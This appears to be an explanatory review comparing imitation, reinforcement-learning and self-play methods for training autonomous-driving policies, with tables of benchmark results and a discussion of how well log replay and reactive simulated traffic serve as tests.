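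The training data consisted of 465 highway recordings of 20 seconds each and 167 simulated dangerous scenarios, such as sudden cut-ins. No human had driven the simulated scenarios, so training on them used only the penalties. The table shows the share of vehicles that failed in held-out scenes, and their average distance from the recorded position after five seconds.

| Method | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Off-road, ordinary scenes | Distance from recording | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
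|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 22.13% | 58.68% | 4.5 m | 17.00% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.89% | 2.48% | 5.0 m | 12.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.23% | 0.20% | 56.9 m | 4.26% |
| BC plus reinforcement learning | 3.08% | 1.88% | 47.3 m | 4.46% |
| RTR | 0.38% | 0.20% | 5.2 m | 3.61% |

In ordinary scenes, closed-loop imitation without a penalty eliminated most of BC's collisions. RTR had fewer than half as many collisions as closed-loop imitation, although the uncertainty on both figures is large.

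In dangerous scenes, the choice of training scenes mattered more. A version of RTR trained only on the highway recordings still collided in 9.60% of cases. Adding the simulated dangerous scenes to its training reduced this to 3.61%. Penalties make it possible to train on such scenes because they don't require a human example.

Zhang and colleagues modeled their BC plus reinforcement learning baseline on BC-SAC, so its row in the table is an outside test of that approach. The baseline did poorly. Its vehicles ended up 47 meters from their recorded positions, with almost all of that distance along the direction of travel, and they braked more than human drivers did. The researchers attribute these results to open-loop imitation.

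That explanation is plausible, but the result may not apply to BC-SAC as Waymo trained it. The Waabi team had about 2.6 hours of recordings, while Waymo had more than 100,000 miles of driving. A policy trained on so few recordings reaches unfamiliar states sooner.

### Pre-training, then a reward that includes the recording

Imitation can also come first, as in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo project that pre-trained a model on recorded traffic and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. Like RTR, the model controls simulated road users, up to 128 at a time. It chooses each one's acceleration from a 13-by-13 grid of options.

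Pre-training is ordinary BC. During fine-tuning, the model drives all the road users for eight seconds, and each receives the following reward at every step:

r = −(distance from its recorded position, in meters) − λ × (1 if it overlaps another road user, otherwise 0).

The weight λ is therefore measured in meters. With λ at 2, one step in contact with another vehicle is penalized as much as being 2 meters further from the recorded path. A car that has to swerve 3 meters off that path to avoid a one-step scrape would score better by scraping the other vehicle.

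The team fine-tuned the model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no critic. For each action, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed, subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation. Suppose the average is −10 and the standard deviation is 5. An action followed by a total of −5 gets a weight of +1, and one followed by −20 gets −2. Training makes the first action more probable and the second less probable, with twice as much weight on the second.

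Peng and colleagues tested the model on a Waymo benchmark that simulates each scene 32 times and scores how well the simulations match what really happened. The collision score measures realism, not the crash rate, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Model with 1 million parameters | Collision score | Off-road score | Overall realism | Average distance from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.490 | 6.3 m |
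| Reinforcement learning only | 0.239 | 0.164 | 0.320 | 7.8 m |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 0.863 | 0.804 | 0.597 | 2.4 m |

The fine-tuned model also beat a pre-trained model ten times its size, which scored 0.549 overall. Some aspects of its motion became slightly less realistic, including how quickly vehicles turned.

The collision penalty contributed little. Without it (λ = 0), fine-tuning already raised the collision score to 0.834, about nine-tenths of the full improvement. Setting λ to 2 raised the score to 0.863, but at 10 it fell to 0.831 and vehicles strayed further from the recordings. Peng and colleagues suspect that distance from the recording gives a useful signal at every step, while collisions are rare and noisy. Most of the gain apparently came from training in closed loop with the recording as a guide, as it did for RTR in ordinary scenes.

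### Penalizing distance from an imitation policy

After pre-training, developers can keep a frozen copy of the imitation policy and penalize the new policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a | s) log[ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the frozen reference, and the sum runs over all actions. It is 0 when the two policies agree. Suppose the reference goes around the van 70% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.25 if the new policy goes around 36% of the time, and 1.20 if it never does.

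Because this last figure is finite, a policy trained with a KL penalty can drop a behavior completely, which BC-SAC's copying loss never allows. If the policy maximizes Q minus the KL divergence, with a weight of 1 on the divergence, its optimal action probabilities are proportional to π₀(a | s)e^Q. When going around is 2 points worse than waiting, the policy goes around about 24% of the time. If the collision penalties are ten times larger, it goes around about five times in a billion, compared with once in 25 under BC-SAC.

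The KL penalty discourages new behavior much more strongly. If the reference gives an emergency swerve a probability of one in a thousand, the swerve has to score about 6.9 points higher than the usual action to become equally likely. The penalty also pulls the policy toward the reference in states that no human driver reached, where the reference may be badly wrong.

Huynh and Nguyen (2024), in *SoftCTRL*, call this problem over-conservation and try to soften it with entropy. They start from SAC, give its entropy term a weight τ, and add ατ log π₀(a | s) to the reward. The two terms combine as follows:

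τH(π) + ατ Σ π log π₀ = (1 − α)τH(π) − ατ KL(π ‖ π₀).

A single setting, α, therefore divides the total weight, τ, between entropy, which rewards variety, and the KL penalty, which favors staying close to the reference. With their preferred values of τ = 1.2 and α = 0.4, entropy has a weight of 0.72 and the KL penalty 0.48.

Training uses the demonstrations in two other ways. The networks start from the imitation policy's weights, and the reward falls by the distance to the recorded position (capped at 20) and by the heading error. A collision lowers the reward by 20, the same as the largest possible distance penalty.

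The team tested the policies on 100 recorded 25-second scenes from Palo Alto, using log replay and three training seeds. In the table, a departure means the car went more than 4 meters off the recorded path. Front, side and rear collisions count separately, so one scene can produce several failures.

| Method | Collisions | Departures | Total failures | Time with strong acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
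| Imitation | 25.3 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 3.9% |
| SAC | 27.0 | 21.3 | 48.3 | 13.6% |
| SAC with KL added directly | 19.3 | 15.3 | 34.7 | 0.3% |
| SoftCTRL | 15.0 | 13.3 | 28.3 | 3.8% |

SoftCTRL had 17% fewer failures than imitation. It had far fewer collisions but left the recorded path more often. Some of those departures may be harmless, because the policy receives no route and can reasonably take a different turn at a junction.

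Zhang and colleagues had already tested replacing RTR's imitation loss with KL penalties. Collisions in ordinary scenes stayed about the same, but vehicles ended up 15 to 26 meters from their recorded positions, compared with 5 meters for RTR. The researchers conclude that an imperfect imitation policy was a worse guide than the recordings. An imitation policy trained on more data might do better.

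Newer planners that work directly from camera images also use KL penalties. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) pre-trains a planner on recorded trajectories, then fine-tunes it with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several trajectories planned for the same scene. If one of four hits a parked car, its reward of −1 is below the group average of −0.25, so training makes it less likely and the other three more likely. If all four collide, they score the same and the planner learns nothing from the comparison.

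WorldRFT uses a single trajectory from the pre-trained planner as its reference, not a probability distribution. The paper's "KL divergence" term is actually a behavior cloning (BC) loss, which measures how probable that trajectory is under the new policy. The planner therefore still learns by imitation during fine-tuning, but it imitates its own pre-trained version.

In open-loop tests on nuScenes, fine-tuning cut the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, while the average distance from the human trajectory rose by only a centimeter, to 0.48 meters. The 83% reduction the paper highlights is relative to a different planner, which collided in 0.30% of cases. On NAVSIM, fine-tuning raised the overall score only from 87.0 to 87.8.

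### Keeping the imitation planner separate

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, argue against fine-tuning an imitation policy with reinforcement learning. They warn that the policy can drift away from good driving, sometimes until it performs worse than before. They also think the starting policy limits how much fine-tuning can improve it. In their view, alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because both still update the same network in conflicting directions.

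PaIR-Drive trains two branches in parallel. The imitation branch learns to reproduce the human trajectory. The second branch starts from the human trajectory and learns changes to it, such as moving left or slowing down. This branch builds a tree of alternative trajectories, scores them in the NAVSIM simulator for safety, progress and comfort, and learns from the scores with GRPO.

On the road there is no human trajectory to start from, so the second branch modifies the imitation branch's plan instead. Another network predicts the score of each alternative and picks the best. Training and driving therefore differ, because the second branch was trained to improve good human plans but now has to correct an imitation policy's mistakes.

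The researchers compared three ways of training the same planner, Transfuser, on NAVSIM. All figures are out of 100.

| Training | Overall score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.0 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 87.9 | 98.0 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| PaIR-Drive | 89.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.1 |

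PaIR-Drive scored highest and had the fewest at-fault collisions. Fine-tuning still preserved what the policy had learned from imitation in this test, and it improved every measure except comfort, which was already perfect. PaIR-Drive, by contrast, lost 6.9 points on comfort. That drop lowers the overall score by little more than one point, because comfort has a weight of only two-twelfths in the NAVSIM formula.

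The final selection step may also explain part of PaIR-Drive's lead. When Lian and colleagues added only that step to another imitation planner, DiffusionDrive, its score rose from 88.1 to 90.2. A 2.1-point gain would be enough to close the gap between fine-tuning and PaIR-Drive on Transfuser. A fairer test would give the fine-tuned planner the same selection step.

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, July 2026), a Qualcomm project, also leaves the imitation planner unchanged but trains the corrections in closed loop. The planner is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text instructions and outputs a path and a speed. The researchers pre-trained it on about 3.1 million examples of expert driving in simulation and then froze it. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that shifts the path left or right at four points ahead of the car and adjusts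 the target speed. Near the van, for example, the network might move the path half a meter to the left and reduce the speed from 8 to 5 meters a second.

The planner earns reward for progress along the route, and minor faults reduce that reward. A collision or traffic-light violation brings a larger penalty and ends the drive. On Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 36 difficult routes of 1 to 2 kilometers, the corrections raised the frozen planner's driving score from 18.4 to 39.9 and its success rate from zero to a quarter of the routes.

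These gains required a lot of training. The score was 39.9 after 100 million simulated steps, but a version trained on 10 million steps with smaller batches scored 12.7, worse than the frozen planner alone. Learning corrections to the planner's output also worked better than replacing it with direct steering and throttle commands, which scored 33.9.

Freezing the imitation planner did not preserve all of its skills, because the corrections can override it where it was right. On Bench2Drive, which has shorter routes, SimLingo already did well. It is an imitation planner built on the same language model as one version of CLEAR. With CLEAR, the success rate rose only from 67.3% to 68.2%. Results for giving way improved from 53.3% to 69.0%, but those for traffic signs fell from 82.5% to 67.9% and those for emergency braking from 88.3% to 83.4%.

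### When the demonstrations are poor

All of these designs assume that the demonstrations are worth copying, at least as a starting point. Lian and colleagues found NAVSIM recordings in which one person drives on the wrong side of the road and another turns left against a traffic light. In some situations, drivers usually make mistakes. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) studies one of these, in which a car's rear tires lose their grip and the car turns further than the driver intends. The driver has to steer into the skid by the right amount while avoiding whatever is ahead, which even skilled drivers rarely do well.

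Lee and Kong show why a hybrid such as BC-SAC has difficulty with these recordings. If the demonstrated action has a lower Q-value than the best action, moving a small probability ε from the demonstrated action to the best one raises the expected return by ε times the difference in Q-value. The move therefore improves the reinforcement learning term but worsens the imitation term.

For example, suppose 90% of recorded drivers steer too far in a skid, and the critic scores this 5 points below the correct response. SAC's best policy would make the mistake less than 1% of the time, while BC-SAC's best policy, with λ = 1, would make it about 23% of the time. A KL penalty with a weight of 1 and no entropy term would reduce that to about 6%, which would still cause many spins.

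Pre-training avoids this direct conflict because the copying stops before reinforcement learning begins. But the policy then has to unlearn the mistake before it can improve, and Lee and Kong warn that this can make training unstable. Training without demonstrations is also difficult, because a policy that starts with random actions on a slippery road seldom recovers and so gets few successes to learn from. Even poor demonstrations may bring it closer to a recovery than random actions would.

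Their own hybrid, Q-Compared Soft Actor-Critic (QC-SAC), aims to learn from such flawed recordings. They tested it in simulation, where a car suddenly began to skid and had to avoid randomly placed obstacles. QC-SAC outperformed the imitation, reinforcement learning and hybrid methods they compared it with. The weighted copying loss in *DAP* addresses the same conflict.

### What recurs, and what can't be compared

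Demonstrations improved safety as well as realism. Waymo's traffic model and SoftCTRL's SAC baseline did worse on both when they trained with no imitation signal beyond the reward or the starting weights. RTR's pure reinforcement learning baseline did avoid collisions, but largely by braking.

Closed-loop training also seems to matter more than exactly where the method uses the demonstrations. For both RTR and Waymo's traffic model, most of the improvement in ordinary scenes came from imitating the recordings in closed loop. Studies that compare a hybrid only with open-loop BC may therefore attribute gains from closed-loop training to the collision penalty.

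Methods that improved safety often did worse on another measure. SoftCTRL left the recorded path more often, PaIR-Drive drove less comfortably, and CLEAR handled traffic signs less well.

The results don't show which design is best, because the studies measured different things. RTR's collision rate is the share of highway vehicles that collide, SoftCTRL's total can count one scene several times, and WorldRFT's nuScenes rate is for plans that no car carried out. Peng and colleagues measured realism instead of crashes. The studies also differ in their rewards, amount of data and starting policies, and most teams built or tuned their own baselines. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, particularly when only one part of the training changes, as in the tests of RTR without dangerous scenes and of Waymo's traffic model without a collision penalty.

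## How much human driving data does a penalty-trained policy need?

The hybrids described so far start from large collections of human driving and use penalties to correct what the policy copied. Fast simulators have also made it practical to train a policy from rewards and penalties without human demonstrations. The other cars in the simulation are often controlled by copies of the same policy, which is called self-play. They all drive badly at first, but the traffic improves as the policy does.

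### Driving without demonstrations

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, an Apple simulator that puts up to 150 road users in each world. A single network drives all of them. It covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on eight GPUs, using eight synthetic maps that were randomly stretched, sheared and flipped. The policy never trained on recorded driving, but it scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner.

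GIGAFLOW's reward has many more terms than BC-SAC's. It rewards reaching the goal, staying in the center of the lane and pointing along it. It penalizes collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and accelerating too hard or too abruptly. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms. The network receives the weights of the car it is driving but not those of other cars, so it has to cope with cars that may run a red light or, rarely, drive against the traffic. At test time, engineers give the network weights that produce cautious driving.

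The training program also skips simulated steps whose outcome was close to what the critic predicted, which can be up to 80% of all steps. This directly addresses the problem of rare scenes, because uneventful driving no longer dominates the average.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses real maps instead of the synthetic ones. The simulator, from Applied Intuition, fills each map with randomly placed cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. The policy scored 94.19 on the same nuPlan test. On InterPlan, which adds obstacles and difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes, it scored 70.87, above the previous best of 63.66. However, the team set the policy's reward inputs separately for each benchmark, which introduced some human judgment about good driving.

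*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy, DriveRL, that outscored the human drivers in nuPlan's recordings. The table compares DriveRL with log replay of the human's car. In the reactive tests, most other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that makes each car keep a safe gap to the one ahead.

| nuPlan test set | Human, replayed traffic | DriveRL, replayed traffic | Human, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
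|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 80.32 | 94.25 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 75.86 | 95.00 |

The large gaps between DriveRL and the human driver in reactive traffic are misleading. The human's car repeats its recorded movements even when the traffic around it departs from the recording, so it can't brake for a car that wasn't there originally. Replayed traffic gives a fairer comparison, and DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4.0 points in that setting.

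None of these three policies trained on human actions, but two of them still depended on recordings.

| | GIGAFLOW | TerraZero | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions to copy | No | No | No |
| Real maps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded starting positions | No | No | Yes |
| Goals taken from where the human went | No | No | Yes |
| Other road users in training | Copies of the policy | Copies and scripted road users | Replayed and IDM traffic |

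DriveRL used 922,703 recorded scenes and replayed the pedestrians' movements from those recordings. It doesn't use self-play by default. When the Xiaomi team had the policy also drive up to ten of the other vehicles, its average score rose only from 93.01 to 93.11. They attribute the small change to the benchmark, where more natural interaction with the IDM cars doesn't raise the score.

A policy that drives from camera images also needs recordings to learn which actions to take from those images. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a self-play policy on simulated positions, then taught a camera-based network to produce the same actions. The second step required 1.83 million recorded frames that paired an image with the positions of everything in the scene, but it did not use what the human driver did next.

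### What the penalties leave open

These results show that a policy can learn to meet a benchmark's definition of safe driving without imitating human drivers, though it may still drive in ways other people don't expect.

Suppose a double-parked van leaves room for only one car at a time. Drivers could agree that the car on the van's side waits, or that it goes first. Either rule works if everyone follows it, and a reward for arriving without a crash is the same under both. Self-play may therefore settle on the rule that human drivers don't use. Cars trained this way would never collide with each other, but one could crash head-on into a human-driven car beside the van.

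Designers can write the missing rules into the reward, but only if they think of them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a detailed map of a real city. Their policies fell short of GIGAFLOW's results, partly because they exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

DriveRL's main reward has no term for red lights. In a separate experiment, adding one cut the rate of red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the recorded human had complied. It also lowered the nuPlan score on every test, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because that score doesn't penalize running a red light. DriveRL's lead over the human drivers is on this same score.

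Adding terms to the reward doesn't necessarily produce a policy that copes with unfamiliar drivers. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies with a simple reward and with one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Both kinds of policy had more at-fault collisions among IDM cars than among copies of themselves, and the gap was larger with the added terms. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's random reward weights an effective remedy, but point out that designers then have to search for the right range of weights instead of the right weights.

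### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations to teach driving conventions instead of encoding them in the reward. They count nine individually tuned terms in GIGAFLOW's reward. Their own reward is +1 for coming within 2 meters of the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. With a reward like this alone, rushing to the goal can be worthwhile at up to a 50% risk of crashing.

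The method has two stages. The researchers first train a policy with BC on a small amount of human driving and freeze it. This frozen policy, τ, is called the anchor. They then train a new policy, π, from scratch by self-play, and add to its training loss the KL penalty

λ E[ KL(τ ‖ π) ], with λ = 0.075.

The average is over the states that π reaches in simulation. Because τ comes first in the formula, the penalty works like a BC loss in which the anchor supplies the actions to copy. This resembles DAgger, except that a cloned driver, which is easier to query, replaces the human expert. Unlike BC-SAC's imitation term, the penalty applies even in states that no human driver has visited.

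Suppose the anchor waits at the van 90% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.14 for a policy that waits 99% of the time and 3.8 for one that goes first 99% of the time. Multiplying by λ gives penalties of about 0.01 and 0.29. The difference is modest, but both rules earn the same reward, so it can determine which one the policy learns.

Trained on 30 minutes of data, the anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The policy trained with this anchor did so in 96.8%, so self-play evidently corrected most of the anchor's mistakes.

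The team trained each policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They tested the policies on 10,000 held-out scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which all other road users followed their recorded paths (log replay). A collision counts as at-fault if the other road user is in front of the policy's car and the car is moving toward them.

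The imitation baseline, SMART, predicts each road user's next short movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its strongest version was trained on the full Waymo training set, which contains 52 days of driving by the recording cars, and then fine-tuned in closed loop.

| Method | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Reached the goal cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
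| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

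Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data did not clearly reduce them further. SMART needed 52 days of driving to get its at-fault collision rate down to 1.6%. Its low rate of clean arrivals matters less because SMART is a traffic model, built to predict movement rather than reach a set destination.

The anchored policy's remaining collisions were also milder. In pure self-play, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles an hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0% did. This is roughly 50 severe crashes per 10,000 scenes for pure self-play and one for the anchored policy.

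But the share of clean arrivals hardly changed, at 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. A rise in off-road events, from 0.6% to 1.4%, almost exactly offset the fall in collisions. Some of those events may be harmless, since a policy that drives more like a human may cross the same mapped road edges that humans do. When the researchers replayed the human drives in the same simulator, 0.8% of them crossed an edge, and 1.2% did once the actions were rounded to the steps available to the policy. An inaccurate anchor could also be pulling the car off the road, and the off-road rate did fall slightly when the anchor was trained on more data.

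With 10 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The difference between the two, collisions that were not the policy's fault, rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. The anchored cars probably got in the way of replayed traffic more often, as BC-SAC did when it fell behind the human's position. With 30 hours of data, collisions that were not the policy's fault were back to 0.6%.

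The 30-minute figure also excludes much of the recorded data used in training. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. These scenes mattered more than the demonstrations. With the same 30 minutes of demonstrations, the at-fault rate fell from 14% to 0.7% as the number of scenes rose from 10 to 50,000. Maps and positions are cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but a company still has to send out cars to record them.

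### Anchoring to a large model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier anchored self-play to a much stronger imitation model, a version of SMART already trained on Waymo's full data set. This reference model takes the whole scene as input, while each self-play driver receives only its surroundings.

Training uses the reference in two ways. At every step the reward includes a weight times log π_ref(a | s), so taking an action to which the reference gives a low probability immediately lowers the driver's reward. A separate KL penalty keeps the driver's action probabilities close to the reference's. This penalty has the two policies in the opposite order from the one Cornelisse and colleagues use, so, like SoftCTRL's, it lets the driver completely drop one of the reference's behaviors.

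With this guidance, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching the goal without losing performance. The reference apparently kept the cars moving, much as demonstrations do in BC-SAC. The trained policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast as its reference.

Wu and colleagues compare several methods on the Waymo realism benchmark, where a higher score means simulated vehicles move more like recorded ones. In their comparison, PPO is self-play with a simple task reward, and CAT-K is the fine-tuned version of SMART. The distance is between the recording and the simulated run closest to it.

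| Method | Source of human behavior | Realism | Distance from recording | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| SPACeR | Pretrained reference | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 6.1 m | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 6% | 9% |

SPACeR's anchor made the driving more human-like but hardly changed its safety. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Cornelisse and colleagues, because SPACeR trained for 1 billion steps, a twentieth as many as their policies, and its collision rate counts every collision.

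TerraZero suggests that self-play may not need human data. Its vehicles were as realistic as SPACeR's and collided far less often. TerraZero used a detailed reward, random driving styles and many scripted road users, so a small anchor to human data may mainly save design work. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, TerraZero was less realistic, scoring 0.688 to SPACeR's 0.729. Pedestrians follow fewer written rules, so their habits may be harder to describe in a reward.

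### BC-SAC's division of labor, reversed

A BC-SAC policy learns most of its driving from demonstrations, drawn from more than 100,000 miles of recordings, and penalties correct its dangerous errors. A policy trained with an anchor learns to drive from rewards and simulated practice, and uses demonstrations to make its driving more humanlike. Half an hour of recordings was enough to achieve much of that.

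The reversal depends on the goal reward. Waymo's SAC baseline got no reward for making progress, so demonstrations made it drive further. Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play policy earns more for arriving early because its reward is discounted, and demonstrations slow it down. It finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average without an anchor to the demonstrations and 6.4 seconds with one. The anchored policy also kept longer following distances and yielded more at intersections.

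Half an hour of human driving, or 200 scenes of nine seconds each, is unlikely to cover everything a driver should know, especially since many Waymo scenes contain little interaction. The anchor can train the policy to keep a normal distance, but its data may not include a driver making way for an ambulance. The test scenes come from the same data set, so they would seldom reveal such a gap.

### Are replayed humans a fair test?

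Cornelisse and colleagues use log replay to measure how compatible a policy is with human drivers. Replayed drivers have human habits, so a policy that expects a different rule at the van will collide with them. But they can't respond to the policy by braking, waving it through or sounding the horn.

Replay also favors any policy that stays close to the recording, because the recorded traffic was reacting to the human driver. The anchored policy averaged 5.9 meters from that driver's recorded position, compared with 14.1 meters for the pure self-play policy. Part of the improvement from 2.1% to 0.7% could therefore come from matching the human's timing, whether or not a faster car would have bothered real drivers.

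One of the team's own experiments shows that a replay score can be a poor measure of general skill. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than any anchored policy. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when copies of these policies drove together, because they had learned to avoid traffic that never reacts.

The researchers also ran the policies through the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, once with replayed humans and once with IDM cars.

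| Method | Human driving copied | At-fault, replayed humans | At-fault, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART | 52 days | 2.7% | Not tested |

The 30-minute anchor roughly halved at-fault collisions with replayed humans but cut those with IDM cars by only about a quarter. The 3-hour anchor made almost no difference among IDM cars. On these harder scenes, the anchored policies lost most of their lead over SMART, with the 30-minute version at 2.6% and SMART at 2.7%.

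IDM traffic isn't a better stand-in for people, since its cars keep to the lane center and follow no conventions beyond leaving a gap. The cars may also hide some of the policy's mistakes by braking for it. Even so, the improvement shrinks when the traffic reacts, which makes it weaker evidence of compatibility than it appears from the replay figures. Neither test includes a person who has to guess what the policy will do next, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results transfer to real roads.

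## Do the gains hold in reactive traffic and on real roads?

Most of the evidence for BC-SAC and later hybrids comes from log replay. Researchers have since built simulators with reactive traffic and realistic camera images. Evidence from real roads is harder to get, and Yang and colleagues list limited real-vehicle evaluation among the main difficulties in judging refined driving policies.

### What replayed traffic gets wrong

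Suppose the car approaches the double-parked van at 10 meters a second, with another car 12 meters behind it. The recorded driver kept going, but the policy brakes gently, at 2 m/s², in case a pedestrian steps out. If the driver behind reacted after one second and braked equally hard, the car behind would stop 2 meters from the policy's car. But the replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the policy's car about 3.5 seconds after the braking starts. Peng and colleagues call this kind of crash a false positive. In 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures, another road user hit the car after it had diverged from the recording, and many of these may be false positives of this kind.

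The same crash also distorts training. BC-SAC's collision term measures the distance to the nearest road user in any direction, so the critic learns a low value for braking early in front of a following vehicle. This gives the policy an incentive to keep the recorded pace even where caution would be sensible.

Replay is also unrealistic when the policy forces its way into traffic. If the policy pulls out around the van in front of an oncoming car, a real driver would probably brake, but the replayed car doesn't, so the policy can't learn when people will make room. And if the recorded driver slowed down for the original human driver, the gap stays open for the policy even if it drives in a way no real driver would have waited for.

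Some researchers adjust the scoring. *OPTED* (2026), a method for fine-tuning camera-based policies, counts only front and side collisions because replayed traffic can't react. This removes false rear-end crashes, but a car that stops in front of someone for no reason also goes unpenalized.

### Simulated drivers that react

IDM cars react only by braking for whatever is ahead, but models trained on recorded traffic can also learn to yield, merge and swerve. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models respond to a car that drives differently than it did in the recording.

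The team used a planner to generate alternative drives for recorded nuPlan scenes. They kept 2,636 drives in which the car changed its speed, position or direction and created a conflict that the other drivers could reasonably avoid. The simulated traffic then had eight seconds to respond. Under log replay, the car collided at least once in 83.46% of scenes. The researchers chose these scenes for their conflicts, so this figure isn't log replay's general error rate.

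The table shows the average number of other vehicles per scene that caused a collision with the car. In the last column, the traffic model also controls the car, as in the usual realism benchmarks.

| Traffic model | Car drives independently | Model also drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | Not tested |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.010 |

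Vehicles controlled by SMART caused about 86% fewer collisions than vehicles replayed from recordings. But they caused about 11 times as many when the car drove independently as when SMART controlled every vehicle, including the car. A model that controls every vehicle can use its prediction of what the car will do to move the others out of the way in advance. CAT-K matches the recordings more closely than SMART but reacts slightly worse. A high realism score is therefore weak evidence that simulated drivers will respond sensibly to a new policy.

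Reactive traffic seems to help training a little. *SimScale* (2025) compares planners trained on simulated data with and without reactive traffic. Although the reactive data set was smaller, using it raised the score on a hard NAVSIM test from 43.7 to 44.4 with one image network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another.

The benefit of training with reactive vehicles may depend on how long the simulation runs. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), it cut collisions in the first second by more than 23% compared with training with replayed vehicles. Between four and six seconds, training with replayed vehicles worked better. An even mix of the two was the most robust, perhaps because replayed vehicles never drift into implausible driving.

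### Do better simulated drivers rank planners more accurately?

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly. Peng and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned traffic model does this better than the pre-trained version.

They built 64 simple planners of varying quality. Each planner scored between 9 and 81 possible movements, in which the car held one steering angle and one acceleration for 6 to 16 steps. The score subtracted 10 for a collision and 1 each for leaving the road or the route, and added a tiny amount for progress. The planner then took the first step of the highest-scoring movement and repeated the process.

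The team ran every planner in traffic controlled by each model and compared each resulting ranking with a reference ranking. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Traffic model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 0.859 | 0.865 |
| 10 million parameters | 0.845 | 0.866 |

The improvement is small, and the reference ranking came from log replay. Peng and colleagues had no real-world results for the planners and considered replay the most neutral substitute, but they say it is a poor choice for simulated traffic because replayed vehicles don't react. Fine-tuning had rewarded the model for keeping vehicles near their recorded positions, so its closer agreement with replay is unsurprising and doesn't show that it predicts real performance better.

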